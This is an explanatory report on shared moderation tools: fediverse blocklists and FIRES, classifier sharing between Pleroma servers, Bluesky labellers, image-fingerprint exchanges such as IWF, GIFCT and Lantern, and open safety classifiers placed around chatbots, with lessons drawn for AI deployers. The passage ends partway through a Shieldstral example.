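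The software engineer Emelia Smith designed FIRES, short for Fediverse Intelligence Replication Endpoint Server, to solve this problem. It is both a standard for exchanging moderation advice and a program that implements it. A FIRES server keeps every change as a new record, including removals, as Smith explained to APC, an association that campaigns for internet rights. For spam.example, the history might look like this:

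1. On 3 March the curator publishes an advisory with the label "spam".
2. On 20 March, after more complaints, the curator adds a recommendation to reject the server's traffic.
3. On 14 April the curator publishes a retraction because the server has a new administrator and the spam has stopped.

A subscriber that last checked on 1 April requests everything newer than the second record and receives only the retraction. Its software can then lift the block if it noted that the block came from this source.

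An advisory is a warning, while a recommendation also suggests whether to accept, filter or reject the traffic, which are options like those of a firewall. A filter might refuse replies from a server but still let people follow accounts there. The labels come from a common vocabulary, so an administrator could accept one source's advice about racism and ignore its advice about spam. This would meet several requests that moderators made in the interviews.

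According to the project's main page, FediMod's *FIRES*, moderators should always make the final decision, and FIRES is not meant for creating blocklists. Busy administrators will probably apply its recommendations automatically anyway, as many network operators do with address blocklists. FIRES also cannot correct entries that have been copied outside the system. If another curator has pasted spam.example into an ordinary file, that file's subscribers will keep the block until the curator notices the retraction.

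Adoption of FIRES has been slow. A grant paid for its development from February 2024 to January 2026 (NLnet, *FediMod FIRES*), but early in 2026 Smith had still found nobody willing to adopt it. That spring a developer converted several existing lists, including FediNuke and IFTAS-DNI, and offered them through a FIRES server, and Smith jokingly awarded the developer a "first implementer badge" (oli, *FIRES allows for advisories against Fediverse actors, as well*). IFTAS had held back because it wanted features that Smith could not deliver before the grant ended. In March, sgrigson's *FIRES Integration* (2026) proposed a change to FediBlockHole that would let it read FIRES records and act on retractions.

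Mastodon's support could make a much bigger difference. Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) announced in April that the project would receive €614,000 from a German government programme for open-source software. The project promised to let administrators subscribe to shared blocklists by the end of 2026, and to implement FIRES. Administrators could apply a list automatically or review its entries as suggestions. But the team had to hire developers first, and Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, July 2026* (2026) reported that it was only then ready to start the funded work.

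Mastodon 5.0, released on 2 December, includes a first experimental version of list synchronisation. It is behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps unfinished functions off by default, and the developers plan to make it more widely available in the next release, according to Paul (2026), in *Mastodon 5.0 launches with a redesigned composer, better navigation, and quick actions*. Most administrators will therefore end the year without built-in subscriptions and still have to upload new files by hand or use a separate tool.

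GoToSocial, a smaller program for running a fediverse server, already lets administrators subscribe to shared lists. Its documentation, *domain permission subscriptions*, also describes a shared allowlist, which a group of servers can use to accept traffic only from one another and from newcomers the group has approved. Administrators then don't have to find every bad server, but their users can talk to far fewer people.

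NodeBB, a forum program that connects to the fediverse, added support for outside blocklists and made two IFTAS lists the default. According to Smith, IFTAS has since mostly shut down for lack of money, although it was apparently still updating its lists in spring 2026. If the updates stop, administrators of NodeBB forums could be relying on abandoned lists they never chose, as some Ubuntu users did with AHBL.

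## Shared classifiers and labels on federated social networks

Most people on a blocked server may have done nothing wrong. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (Hassan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) scored the public posts of about 1,600 people on blocked servers that ran Pleroma, a fediverse program similar to Mastodon. By its measure, 95.8% of these people were not harmful.

Operators could spare such people by sharing judgements about individual posts and images. They could copy one another's classifiers, subscribe to labels, or pay for a common service that checks content for all of them. People have tried all three on federated networks, but they have copied classifiers only in an experiment.

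### Borrowing a classifier from another server

For *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022), Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues collected 9.9 million posts from 30 large Pleroma servers. Perspective, the automated scorer that Colglazier and colleagues also used, labelled about 12% of them toxic. On 26 of the servers, most of the toxic posts came from other servers, so an administrator who moderated only local users would have missed most of them.

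The researchers trained a separate classifier for each server. Some Pleroma servers run on small, cheap computers, so they chose a simple method that adds up a weight for each word in a post. It ignores word order, so it scores "you are stupid" and "are you stupid" the same. Training took about four minutes on average and needed little memory.

Labels were much harder to get than computing power. Bin Zia and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless posts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. If 12% of posts are toxic, a program that labels every post harmless has a macro-F1 of about 0.47. Classifiers trained on a server's first 500 posts did only slightly better, averaging 0.52. With 10,000 posts they reached 0.75, and they needed still more posts to reach 0.80.

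At five seconds a post, an administrator would need about 14 hours to label 10,000 posts, and a small server may not have that many. Bin Zia and colleagues also tried using the content warnings that people put on their own posts as labels, instead of labeling by hand, but these agreed with Perspective hardly more often than chance. People also put warnings on posts that aren't toxic, such as news about wars.

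A server without enough labels could borrow a classifier, but the results depended heavily on which server had trained it:

| Source of the classifier | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None: every post counts as harmless (calculated) | 0.47 |
| The server's own first 500 posts | 0.52 |
| The server's own first 10,000 posts | 0.75 |
| 80% of all the server's own posts | 0.84 |
| Borrowed from my.dirtyhobby.xyz | 0.69 |
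| Borrowed from kitty.social | 0.89 |
| Borrowed from the three most similar servers, by majority vote | 0.89 |

The classifier from my.dirtyhobby.xyz, a server for adult content, scored 0.95 on that server's own posts. About 93% of those posts were about sex, compared with 1.4% on the other servers. This kind of classifier relies entirely on the weights it gives to words. Posts that are almost entirely about sex contain few of the insults people use in political arguments, and a classifier trained on them may penalize words that are harmless elsewhere. A borrowed classifier therefore helps to the extent that both communities use the same words in the same way.

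Bin Zia and colleagues built a system called ModPair to find good matches without letting servers read each other's posts:

1. Each server computes a weight for every word in its posts. The weight is the word's frequency multiplied by ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1, where n is the number of posts and d is the number that contain the word. With 9,999 posts, the multiplier is 5.6 for a word in 99 of them and 1.7 for a word in 4,999, so common words count for less.
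2. Servers exchange these weights and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the servers have no words in common. Suppose the weights for "game", "install" and "election" are 3, 1 and 0 on one server, 2, 1 and 0 on a second, and 0, 1 and 3 on a third. The first two servers have a similarity of 0.99, while the first and third have 0.10.
3. Each server downloads the classifiers of the three most similar servers. The average file is only 3.2 megabytes.
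4. The three classifiers vote on each new post.

About 83% of the classifiers ModPair picked were among the three that worked best for the server. The average score rose from 0.84 with a server's own classifier to 0.89 with ModPair. The score fell by about 1% in a version for larger networks, where each server compared itself with only five others, chosen because their users had many followers in common.

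The classifier from kitty.social did as well on average as the three that ModPair selected. This server had unusually many posts, many of them presumably from other servers, so its classifier was trained on a wide range of topics. One good general classifier might have been enough for most servers, with matching reserved for unusual communities. Because servers exchange posts, some of the posts used to test a borrowed classifier may also have been in its training data, which would make borrowing look more effective than it is.

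A more serious limitation is that Perspective labelled every post by the same standard, whereas real administrators apply different ones. ModPair compares vocabulary, not rules. Users of a feminist server and a trans support server might both talk mostly about gender, while the servers' administrators have opposite ideas of what counts as abuse.

Bin Zia and colleagues simulated disagreement between servers by treating each server's favourite topic as harmless, and ModPair's score fell by only 2.2%. But ModPair matches servers that discuss the same topics, so the matched servers often had the same exemption. The test did not include servers that discuss the same topic under opposite rules. An AI deployer should therefore be careful about borrowing a classifier from a company whose users ask about the same subjects but which permits different answers.

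Borrowing classifiers also doesn't remove the need for labels. The donors' classifiers were trained on most of their servers' posts, far more than a volunteer could label by hand. ModPair needed only ten of the 30 classifiers, so fewer servers have to label posts, but each of them still has to label as many. A malicious server could also offer a classifier that lets its own users' abuse through. A vote among three classifiers limits the damage from one bad donor, but Bin Zia and colleagues left protection against such attacks to later research.

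### How labels work on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network that had 41 million users at the end of 2025. Its posts are public, and anyone can run a labeller, a service that reads them and attaches short tags such as "spam" or "spoiler" to posts or accounts. Its protocol lets a labeller sign each label cryptographically, so software can check who issued it.

Users subscribe to the labellers they want and choose, for each kind of label, whether the app hides the post, puts a warning in front of it, or shows it with only a small badge. With a DNS blocklist, the mail server's administrator decides how to handle listed senders for all the server's users.

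Bluesky launched its own labeller in April 2023 and opened the system to others in March 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that 62 accounts had announced themselves as labellers by 1 May 2024, but only 36 had issued a label. Community labellers issued 88.7% of all labels that April. By far the busiest one marked images that lacked a text description for blind users, and others in the top five marked screenshots, animated images, AI-generated pictures and spoilers for a video game. These labels were useful to the people who wanted them but did little against abuse.

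*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) reports 307 active labellers in a snapshot from April 2025. By then, community labellers had issued 34.5 million labels and Bluesky itself had issued 12.3 million.

Labellers rarely confirm each other's labels. In the 2024 data, only 3.2% of labelled items had labels from more than one labeller, and just nine items had the same label from two labellers. There was no common list of labels, so labellers used different names for similar things. A user who wanted two independent opinions before hiding a post would hardly ever have got them, whereas a mail server can require matches on two blocklists.

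Sokoto and colleagues found more evidence that communities apply different standards. They studied Bluesky's blocklists, which users also create and share, and trained a separate classifier for each of 858 popular or large lists to predict which accounts were on it. Over 90% of these classifiers did better than a single classifier that predicted whether anybody had blocked an account. Some of that advantage is expected, since accounts on a list of cryptocurrency promoters have more in common than accounts blocked for any reason. But the finding fits the Pleroma results, where the best classifier for a server depended on what its users talked about.

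### How fast and accurate Bluesky's own labels are

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) counted 18.3 million labels from Bluesky's own labeller in 2025. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for pornography, 8.4 days for rude posts, 10.8 days for threats and 13 days for intolerance. Bluesky (2026) confirms in its report on the year that software applies the fast labels and people apply the slow ones. Most readers of a rude post will have seen it long before its label arrives. Among community labellers in 2024, the busiest also tended to be the fastest, probably because they were automated.

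Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 labelled posts by hand and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They sampled roughly equal numbers from nine categories, but most of Bluesky's labels are for pornography, and they agreed with every pornography label they checked. Weighting each category by its size gives a precision of about 95%. Precision was only 51% for rude posts, but nearly all of these were replies, and the reviewers could not see the conversations they belonged to.

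Recall was much lower. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the reviewers found 27 harmful ones, and Bluesky had labelled six of them. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. The software had caught six of the ten posts in its categories, and the human moderators had labelled none of the other 17. The moderators' result is reasonable given that they mostly review what users report, but it means a subscriber shouldn't take the absence of a label as evidence that a post is harmless.

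Some of the software's misses came from Bluesky's settings, not the classifier. Bluesky sends every image and video to a company called Hive, whose classifier scores it in many visual categories. Bluesky then applies its own rules to the scores. Singh and colleagues looked for unlabelled images similar to labelled ones and found 36 that Bluesky should have caught. In 22 cases, Hive's classifier gave a fairly high score that fell below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it gave a high score in a category that Bluesky's rules ignored. Two operators who share a classifier but set different thresholds will therefore get different filters.

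### What Bluesky still decides centrally

In *Bluesky's approach to decentralised moderation*, Belshaw quotes Bluesky's announcement that independent services would come "on top of what Bluesky requires". Bluesky's own labeller is on by default. Users can change how the app treats many of its labels, but as of 2024 they could not unsubscribe from it.

Labels that begin with an exclamation mark take effect only if they come from Bluesky. One of them, "!takedown", removes a post or account from Bluesky's systems regardless of the user's settings. Bluesky took down 2.45 million accounts and pieces of content in 2025. It also runs labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with local law, and people who connect from those countries can't change the settings. Singh and colleagues found only 115 labels from these labellers, all from the German, Turkish and Brazilian ones.

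The company also pays for much of the infrastructure that makes independent labelling easy. Its central index subscribes to every known labeller and stores all the labels. This makes a labeller so cheap to run that six of the 62 in 2024 used home internet connections, but the index costs more as labellers multiply. A group of AI deployers would need someone to pay for an equivalent index. They could label models on a public hub much as Bluesky's labellers label posts, but outside labellers could label private prompts only if they were allowed to read them.

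### Abuse images on small servers

An administrator who unknowingly stores child sexual abuse material may face a criminal investigation, so missing this material is more serious than missing an insult. In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, Thiel and DiResta (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory measured how common known abuse material was on Mastodon. They checked public posts from 25 of the largest accessible servers over two days, using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that compares fingerprints of images with those of known abuse images.

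We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report* reports 112 matches for known child sexual abuse material among about 325,000 posts, plus 1,930 uses of hashtags that pointed to trade in such material or to grooming. Most of the matches were on one Japanese server, so the total is a poor guide to a typical server, but a few came from large mainstream ones. Posts also spread to other servers, and a server that deleted a post did not always send the others a request to delete their copies.

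Small servers could not easily run the same check. Organisations that control the fingerprints vet applicants, and IFTAS, which also published some of Mastodon's best-known server blocklists, reported that child-safety bodies were not open to working with thousands of separate servers. IFTAS therefore set up a service to deal with those bodies on behalf of all its members.

A participating server automatically sent each new post to IFTAS, which discarded posts without images or video. IFTAS fetched the files from the remaining posts, computed their fingerprints and compared them with several databases. A person reviewed every match. IFTAS then reported confirmed material to NCMEC (the American clearing house for such reports), notified the server and kept the evidence that the law required. Volunteer administrators did not have to search for the material or work out how to report it.

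IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) gives the results of the pilot, which ran mainly over 26 weeks. Eight servers with about 30,000 monthly active users sent 3.9 million posts containing 1.86 million media files. IFTAS filed 53 reports about 80 of the files. Commercial databases produced most of the handful of false positives and found much less than child-protection charities' databases did.

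This amounts to about two confirmed files per 100,000 posts, compared with 34 matches per 100,000 in the Stanford study. The gap does not show that the fediverse had become safer, because the eight servers had volunteered for scanning and a single server accounted for most of Stanford's matches. IFTAS also left out some matches that its reviewers lacked the expertise to classify.

### Why IFTAS closed the service

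The technology alone cost over $60,000 a year. That is only about $2 per active user in the pilot, but the users weren't paying. IFTAS raised just under $10,000 in 2024. This included regular donations of about $400 a month, enough to have covered 8% of the technology bill. Legal advice and human review cost far more. FediForum's *Moderating the Fediverse* (2025), the notes from a June 2025 session, gives the budget for the abuse-material work as about $650,000.

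IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* reports that the organisation approached dozens of foundations and hundreds of companies and charities, all of which thought the work was vital but "not aligned" with their funding goals. IFTAS had two grant applications pending specifically for work on abuse material, but it could not find the matching money it needed to make proper use of the grants. In March 2025 it shut down the detection service, along with its Bluesky labeller and its blocklist tool, FediCheck.

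All eight servers lost their protection at once. A server that had borrowed a Pleroma classifier could have kept using its copy even if the server that shared it had disappeared. The copy might also stay fairly accurate over time. In Bin Zia and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on a server's earliest posts did about as well as those trained on posts from its whole history, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

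IFTAS could not have turned its detection service into a file in the same way. IFTAS (2025) released FediCheck's code, so anyone could run it, and kept the detection service's code in case it found new funding. But anyone running the detection code on a server would still need the expensive parts of the service every year: permission to use the fingerprint databases, someone to review the matches, and legal advice about reporting and storing them.

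Small servers still have some options. Cloudflare scans for known abuse material at no charge, but only for its own customers. In July 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offered fediverse servers a tool for blocking such material, as IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) describes. Both options depend on a larger organisation that already has access to the fingerprints and its own funding. IFTAS still operates, but on a much smaller scale. It has since closed its online community for moderators but continues its policy work. In January 2026 it published its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report*, a survey of moderators from 184 services with over seven million accounts.

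## Exchanges of image fingerprints and account reports

IFTAS could scan its members' posts for abuse images only because other organisations had already found the images and computed their fingerprints. Such organisations use perceptual fingerprints because exact ones would miss copies that somebody had resized or saved again. Perceptual fingerprints stay similar after these changes, much as Rspamd's fuzzy fingerprints do when a spammer changes a word.

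### How similar images get similar codes

In 2019, Facebook released its image fingerprinting program PDQ for anyone to use. PDQ reduces an image to its coarse pattern of light and dark and describes that pattern with 256 numbers. It then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others. Saving the image at lower quality changes the fine detail but hardly affects the coarse pattern, so most of the 256 bits stay the same.

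Software compares two codes by counting the positions where they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. If the codes had eight bits instead of 256, the original might have the code 10110010 and a recompressed copy 10110011, a distance of 1. An unrelated image with the code 01100110 would differ from the original in four positions. Unrelated codes differ in about half their positions on average.

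McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested PDQ and five other methods on a million photographs and made altered copies of 250,000 of them. The averages for PDQ, converted into bits, were:

| Compared with the original | Bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Copy saved at low quality | 2 |
| Copy enlarged by half | 6 |
| Thumbnail | 18 |
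| Copy with a small watermark | 26 |
| Copy with 5% cut from each side | 83 |
| Unrelated image | 128 |

PDQ's developers recommend counting two images as a match if their fingerprints differ by 30 bits or fewer. This threshold catches nearly all recompressed and enlarged copies but few cropped ones. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) tested it on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. The threshold caught 99.96% of copies converted to another file format but missed just over half of those with a large, solid logo added.

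A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a threshold of about 83 bits, which gave PDQ a false-positive rate of 1%. That threshold would still miss about half of the cropped copies in McKeown and Buchanan's test. IFTAS's pilot found 80 confirmed files among 1.86 million, so a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 18,600 false matches, or more than 230 for each real one. The false-positive rate also tends to rise as a list grows, because each upload could match more entries by chance.

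A newly generated image will not match a fingerprint list at any sensible threshold, because it is not a copy of anything on the list. It will typically differ from each entry by about 128 bits, as any unrelated picture would. *CaseLinker* (2026), which presents software for analysing child abuse cases, describes this as a fundamental limit of all fingerprint-matching systems. A list can help companies block copies of a new image only after a person or a classifier has found it.

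### From a verified image to a match

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity, describes how it handles images in IWF's *All-time hash data*. An image goes through these steps:

1. An analyst finds it. An assessor then looks at it and grades its severity, and a separate team reviews the assessments for accuracy and consistency.
2. If it is criminal, the IWF computes its fingerprint and adds details about what it shows, so that companies and police in other countries can apply their own legal definitions.
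3. A company that subscribes to the list computes a fingerprint of each new upload and compares it with the entries. The company never needs a copy of the original image.
4. If the fingerprints match, the company can block the upload automatically or ask a person to look at it first.

The human check in the last step matters more for terrorist videos than for abuse images of children. For both, a reviewer can spot a chance match between two unrelated pictures. But a video of a terrorist attack might also appear in a news report or a human rights archive, and its fingerprint does not show why somebody posted it. Abuse images of children have no such legitimate uses on a social network.

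### Who verifies the entries

The IWF and the American clearing house NCMEC supply fingerprint lists to companies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which began in 2017 with four member companies, runs a similar database of fingerprints of terrorist content. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, runs Lantern, through which companies exchange fingerprints, links and reports about accounts.

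| | IWF list | GIFCT database | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.2 million fingerprints | About 2.4 million fingerprints | 983,602 signals shared in 2025 |
| Members at the end of 2025 | 54 subscribers | 39, not all of which use the database | 31 |
| Who verifies an entry | IWF staff | Usually the company that submits it | The company that submits it |
| Who has access | Members, and users of a separate blocking tool | Members that sign a sharing agreement | Companies that pass a review and sign a legal agreement |
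| Oversight | The IWF's board; a human rights audit in 2013 | A board of member companies; an independent advisory committee | The Tech Coalition; outside human rights reviews |

The IWF's entries are the best verified because its own staff look at every image. In 2025 they assessed 514,831 images and videos and added 317,101 to the list. They also use records from the British police database, which can confirm that a victim who looks like an adult was under 18.

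GIFCT relies mostly on the companies that submit entries, which have to follow its published criteria. Other members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of the fingerprints had any feedback by the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Nearly all of the feedback was favourable, but members chose which entries to comment on, so this feedback is weak evidence about the other 98%.

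These entries are also hard to check later. Nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a picture, which is good for privacy, but a company that has deleted its copy of the picture can no longer examine what it submitted. GIFCT gives this as one reason members remove entries. An AI deployer who shared only fingerprints of harmful images would likewise have to store the images or lose the ability to correct mistakes.

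### How Lantern passes on account reports

An offender may approach a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service. Each company then has only part of the evidence. The Tech Coalition launched Lantern in 2023 so that companies could tell each other about such activity.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which the police asked Meta about a man who was producing and distributing abuse material. Meta reported what it found to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. The payment company Block used those signals to find 18 accounts on its Cash App service connected to suspected sales or purchases of such material. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities.

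A company that shares a signal through Lantern must first review it by hand and tag it with the kind of abuse involved. Suppose it reports the username of somebody it has banned for grooming, and a gaming company finds an account with the same name. The gaming company must not ban the account on the signal alone, since the name could belong to someone else. Its investigators have to examine the account's activity on their own service, and can act only if it broke the company's own rules. Lantern has no function for enforcing bans automatically.

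At the end of 2025 Lantern had 28 technology companies and three financial institutions as members. During the year they shared 574,702 links, 369,230 fingerprints, 32,729 keywords and AI prompts, and 6,941 pieces of account information. Account information, the most sensitive kind of signal, was therefore only 0.7% of the total. Companies reported these actions as a result of signals from other members, with the earlier figures taken from Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*:

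| Companies acted against | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Links | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The Tech Coalition treats the 2025 totals as minimums because companies don't have to report results. It attributes changes between years partly to how companies handle signals and count outcomes. But more than twice as many companies reported results in 2025 as in 2024, so missing reports probably don't explain why action against accounts fell by 69%. The Tech Coalition also acknowledges that members are sharing less account information and that some signals concern old activity that other companies have already dealt with.

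Few members have automated any of the work, which is probably another problem. Only five had connected their own software to Lantern, while 22 used its web interface and four had not finished setting up access. Investigators can look up a username by hand, but they can't compare every upload with 369,230 fingerprints that way.

### Privacy and wrongly reported accounts

A wrong account report can do more harm than a wrong fingerprint that gets a picture removed, because it can put a person under suspicion at several companies, including one that handles their money. The consultancy BSR reviewed Lantern's expansion into finance because of this risk. People who lose access to financial services may also struggle to exercise other rights.

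Lantern's main protection is that each company must investigate for itself. Applicants also need trained investigators and a privacy policy that tells users how the company shares their information. Members must delete old signals on a set schedule and complete annual training. When the suspected offender is a child, the reporting company takes extra care to verify the case and shares the signal only with the company directly concerned.

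Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, and the Tech Coalition then keeps only the type of signal and the date of removal. This helps protect the privacy of the people concerned, but nobody can tell from Lantern's records how many of the 453 were mistakes and how many had expired.

Lantern also depends heavily on one of its members, Meta, which hosts it for free on ThreatExchange, a system Meta built for sharing security information. The Tech Coalition decides who gets access to Lantern but would need a new host if Meta withdrew its support.

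### The "content cartel" argument

In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) criticises companies that cooperate to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Douek's main concern is that one company's mistake can spread to all the others. If a GIFCT member submits a documentary clip as terrorist propaganda, several platforms may reject it, and the filmmaker may have no way to discover who made the original decision.

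GIFCT replies that a new entry never triggers automatic removal on another member's platform, and that each company applies its own rules. The operators of DNS blocklists made much the same defense. Douek answers that small companies lack the time to check every match, so in practice they must either trust the larger companies' decisions or do without the database.

But small companies can also make worse decisions without help. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with supporters of Islamic State. He had trouble moderating Arabic posts, and one option was to remove them all. Douek acknowledges that joining GIFCT gave the site's operator a less drastic way to find propaganda.

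The criticism is stronger for terrorist content than for child abuse images, because companies disagree much more about what should count. Douek calls "glorification of terrorist acts" a notoriously vague category, and in 2025 it still accounted for about three quarters of the labels that GIFCT's members used to describe behaviour. The evidence that errors spread between platforms is weaker. Douek's examples include YouTube's deletion of over 100,000 videos from an archive of human rights abuses in Syria, but that was one company's moderation. Outsiders can't inspect GIFCT's database, so they can't measure how often a bad entry affects several platforms.

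A well-documented case of a shared error, or at least a shared overreaction, involves the IWF's separate list of web addresses. In December 2008 the IWF added the Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the band Scorpions whose cover showed a naked child. The Register's *IWF pulls Wikipedia from child porn blacklist* (2008) reports that six British internet providers then sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few intermediate servers. Some also blocked the article's text. The rerouting made huge numbers of people appear to share a handful of IP addresses. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer block individual vandals, so they stopped most people in Britain from editing without an account.

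The IWF reversed its decision within days. It still thought the image might break the law, but it cited the image's age and wide availability and said the listing had the opposite of its intended effect. The providers' technical choices caused much of the damage. Wikipedia was famous enough to get a quick correction, but a small website might have waited far longer. Douek notes that a human rights audit in 2013 still found the IWF's appeals process and the independence of its inspections "insufficiently robust".

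Douek also warns that governments can pressure one central database more easily than dozens of companies. Technology companies hesitated to build the terrorism database, and one executive predicted that governments "would all come knocking". The companies agreed in 2016, after European politicians threatened legislation. NCMEC is a private organisation but is especially close to the state, and in 2016 a US court held that it legally qualified as a government entity. This shows that governments can influence whether such exchanges exist and how they operate, though Douek does not describe a government forcing a particular entry into one.

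### What the organisations changed

GIFCT originally accepted only material connected with groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mostly al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State. In 2019 it began to accept attackers' own videos. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that the original rule still excluded the manifestos of far-right attackers, even though they incited violence, and GIFCT added manifestos after the 2021 review. The change made the database less one-sided but gave members harder judgements to make.

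Other reforms concerned accuracy and control. GIFCT's *Transparency Report 2022* gave the results of GIFCT's first review of a sample of entries. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that START, an American terrorism research centre, later helped produce recommendations on transparency and accuracy for GIFCT to implement during 2025. An early human rights assessment had recommended elected board members, and GIFCT's members chose Discord and Twitch for board seats in 2026.

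These reforms only partly meet Douek's demands. Discord and Twitch make the board more varied, but they are companies affected by GIFCT's decisions and don't represent users. Douek also wants independent experts to have the information they need to check decisions, and a successful appeal on one platform to correct the shared database. GIFCT requires every member to offer appeals, but a user who wins one will benefit on other platforms only if someone also corrects the shared entry. Regular outside checks of randomly chosen entries would be especially useful, because they would estimate accuracy much better than voluntary feedback on 2% of the database.

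BSR warned the Tech Coalition that publishing more details about Lantern could help offenders manipulate it, expose companies to legal scrutiny and attract pressure from governments. These risks are a good reason to withhold investigative methods but a weak reason to withhold error rates.

### What small platforms and AI developers can join

A small platform can easily get fingerprinting software. PDQ is free, and so is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, though PhotoDNA users have to sign a licence. Getting the lists of fingerprints is harder. The IWF supplies its list to members, and its *Hashing insights* describes a tool called Image Intercept that lets non-member organisations block known images. Ofcom, the British regulator, now includes fingerprint matching in its codes for online services, which gives platforms another reason to seek access to the lists.

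To join GIFCT, a company has to ban terrorism in its public rules, handle reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to the UN's human rights principles for business. It must also show interest in technical tools and support civil society groups. GIFCT gives applicants free help meeting these conditions, and three companies used it to publish their first transparency reports in 2025. Few hobbyists who run a model at home would do all this.

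Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including the AI developer Anthropic and the code-hosting service GitHub. Neither was on GIFCT's list of companies that used the database or were connecting to it. Members can also get research and warnings about attacks, which may be more useful than the database to a company whose service produces text.

Lantern takes more staff time than the other two exchanges because members need people who can investigate each signal. BSR thinks Lantern can help smaller companies decide which accounts to examine first, but says companies need dedicated resources to use it effectively. A deployer with three employees would probably get more from an image list, but only if its users could upload images, since a text-only service would have nothing to compare with the list.

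### AI-generated abuse images

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, 4,586 of these were images. British law treats realistic generated images like photographs, so the IWF adds them to its lists. Companies can then block copies, but someone with a suitable open-weight model can keep producing images that match no entry.

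Generated images also make police work harder. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that investigators may struggle to tell whether a picture shows a real child who needs protection, and that AI editing can remove details that would help them find the child. When companies report images to NCMEC, some note AI involvement only if they are confident of it or their own service generated the image, and others do so inconsistently or not at all. A deployer that reported its own model's output would know that AI was involved and could easily say so.

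Lantern's members have started to share information about the tools as well as the images. They shared 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All were links from social media companies, most commonly to "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. A link can help a social network or an app store remove access to the service, but it does not identify the model the service uses. If the operator moves the same model to a new website, other companies will need a new link.

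In the IWF's polling, 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems were safe by design. Such a requirement could affect future models and the companies that distribute them, but not the copies people already have.

Prompts are probably the most useful part of Lantern for AI deployers, because deployers can compare them with what their users type. Lantern's total of 32,729 includes both prompts and ordinary keywords, so it doesn't show how many are prompts. The Tech Coalition planned a working group for 2026 where companies that offer AI services could agree on how to share and use such signals.

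## Openly released safety classifiers and shared written policies

Several companies now offer their safety classifiers for download. A classifier can score text that nobody has seen before, such as a newly worded request for malware, while a fingerprint list can only recognise content that somebody has already found.

### Putting a classifier around a model

Suppose a company runs an open-weight chatbot. To add a downloaded classifier, it changes the program that passes messages between its users and the chatbot:

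1. When a user sends a message, the program first passes it to the classifier, which can run on the same machine.
2. If the classifier flags the message, the program refuses it and the chatbot never processes it.
3. Otherwise the chatbot writes an answer, and the program passes the message and the answer to the classifier together.
4. The program then shows the answer, withholds it or saves it for a person to review.

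Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that every check adds delay and cost. The program can hide the input check's delay by running the check while the chatbot starts work. The output check's delay is harder to hide. Chatbots usually display an answer word by word, but many classifiers need the whole answer, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists as a major limitation. With such classifiers, the deployer must either make users wait or risk withdrawing text they have already read.

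### From fixed categories to written rules

Most open classifiers of 2024 had fixed categories of harm, such as violence or hate speech. Their developers trained them on many examples labelled under one set of rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this kind of classifier never receives the rules and has to infer them from the examples. A deployer who wants different rules has to retrain the classifier on new examples.

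A policy-steerable classifier judges content against a written rule supplied by its user, so a deployer can change the rule by editing a sentence. This matters because the same text can be fine on a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental health service. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that nearly all the open safety models released in 2026 work this way. The boundary between these classifiers and those with built-in categories is blurred. Google's ShieldGemma, from 2024, came with its own categories but also accepts a written guideline, and developers disagree about which type it is.

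### One call to Shieldstral

The French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a policy-steerable classifier for text and images, in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Suppose a homework service for teenagers wants to catch questions about hurting people. Each call to Shieldstral has three parts:

- **Instruction:** "Judge messages sent to a homework service for teenagers. Apply a strict standard."
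- **Question:** "Does this message ask how to injure someone?"
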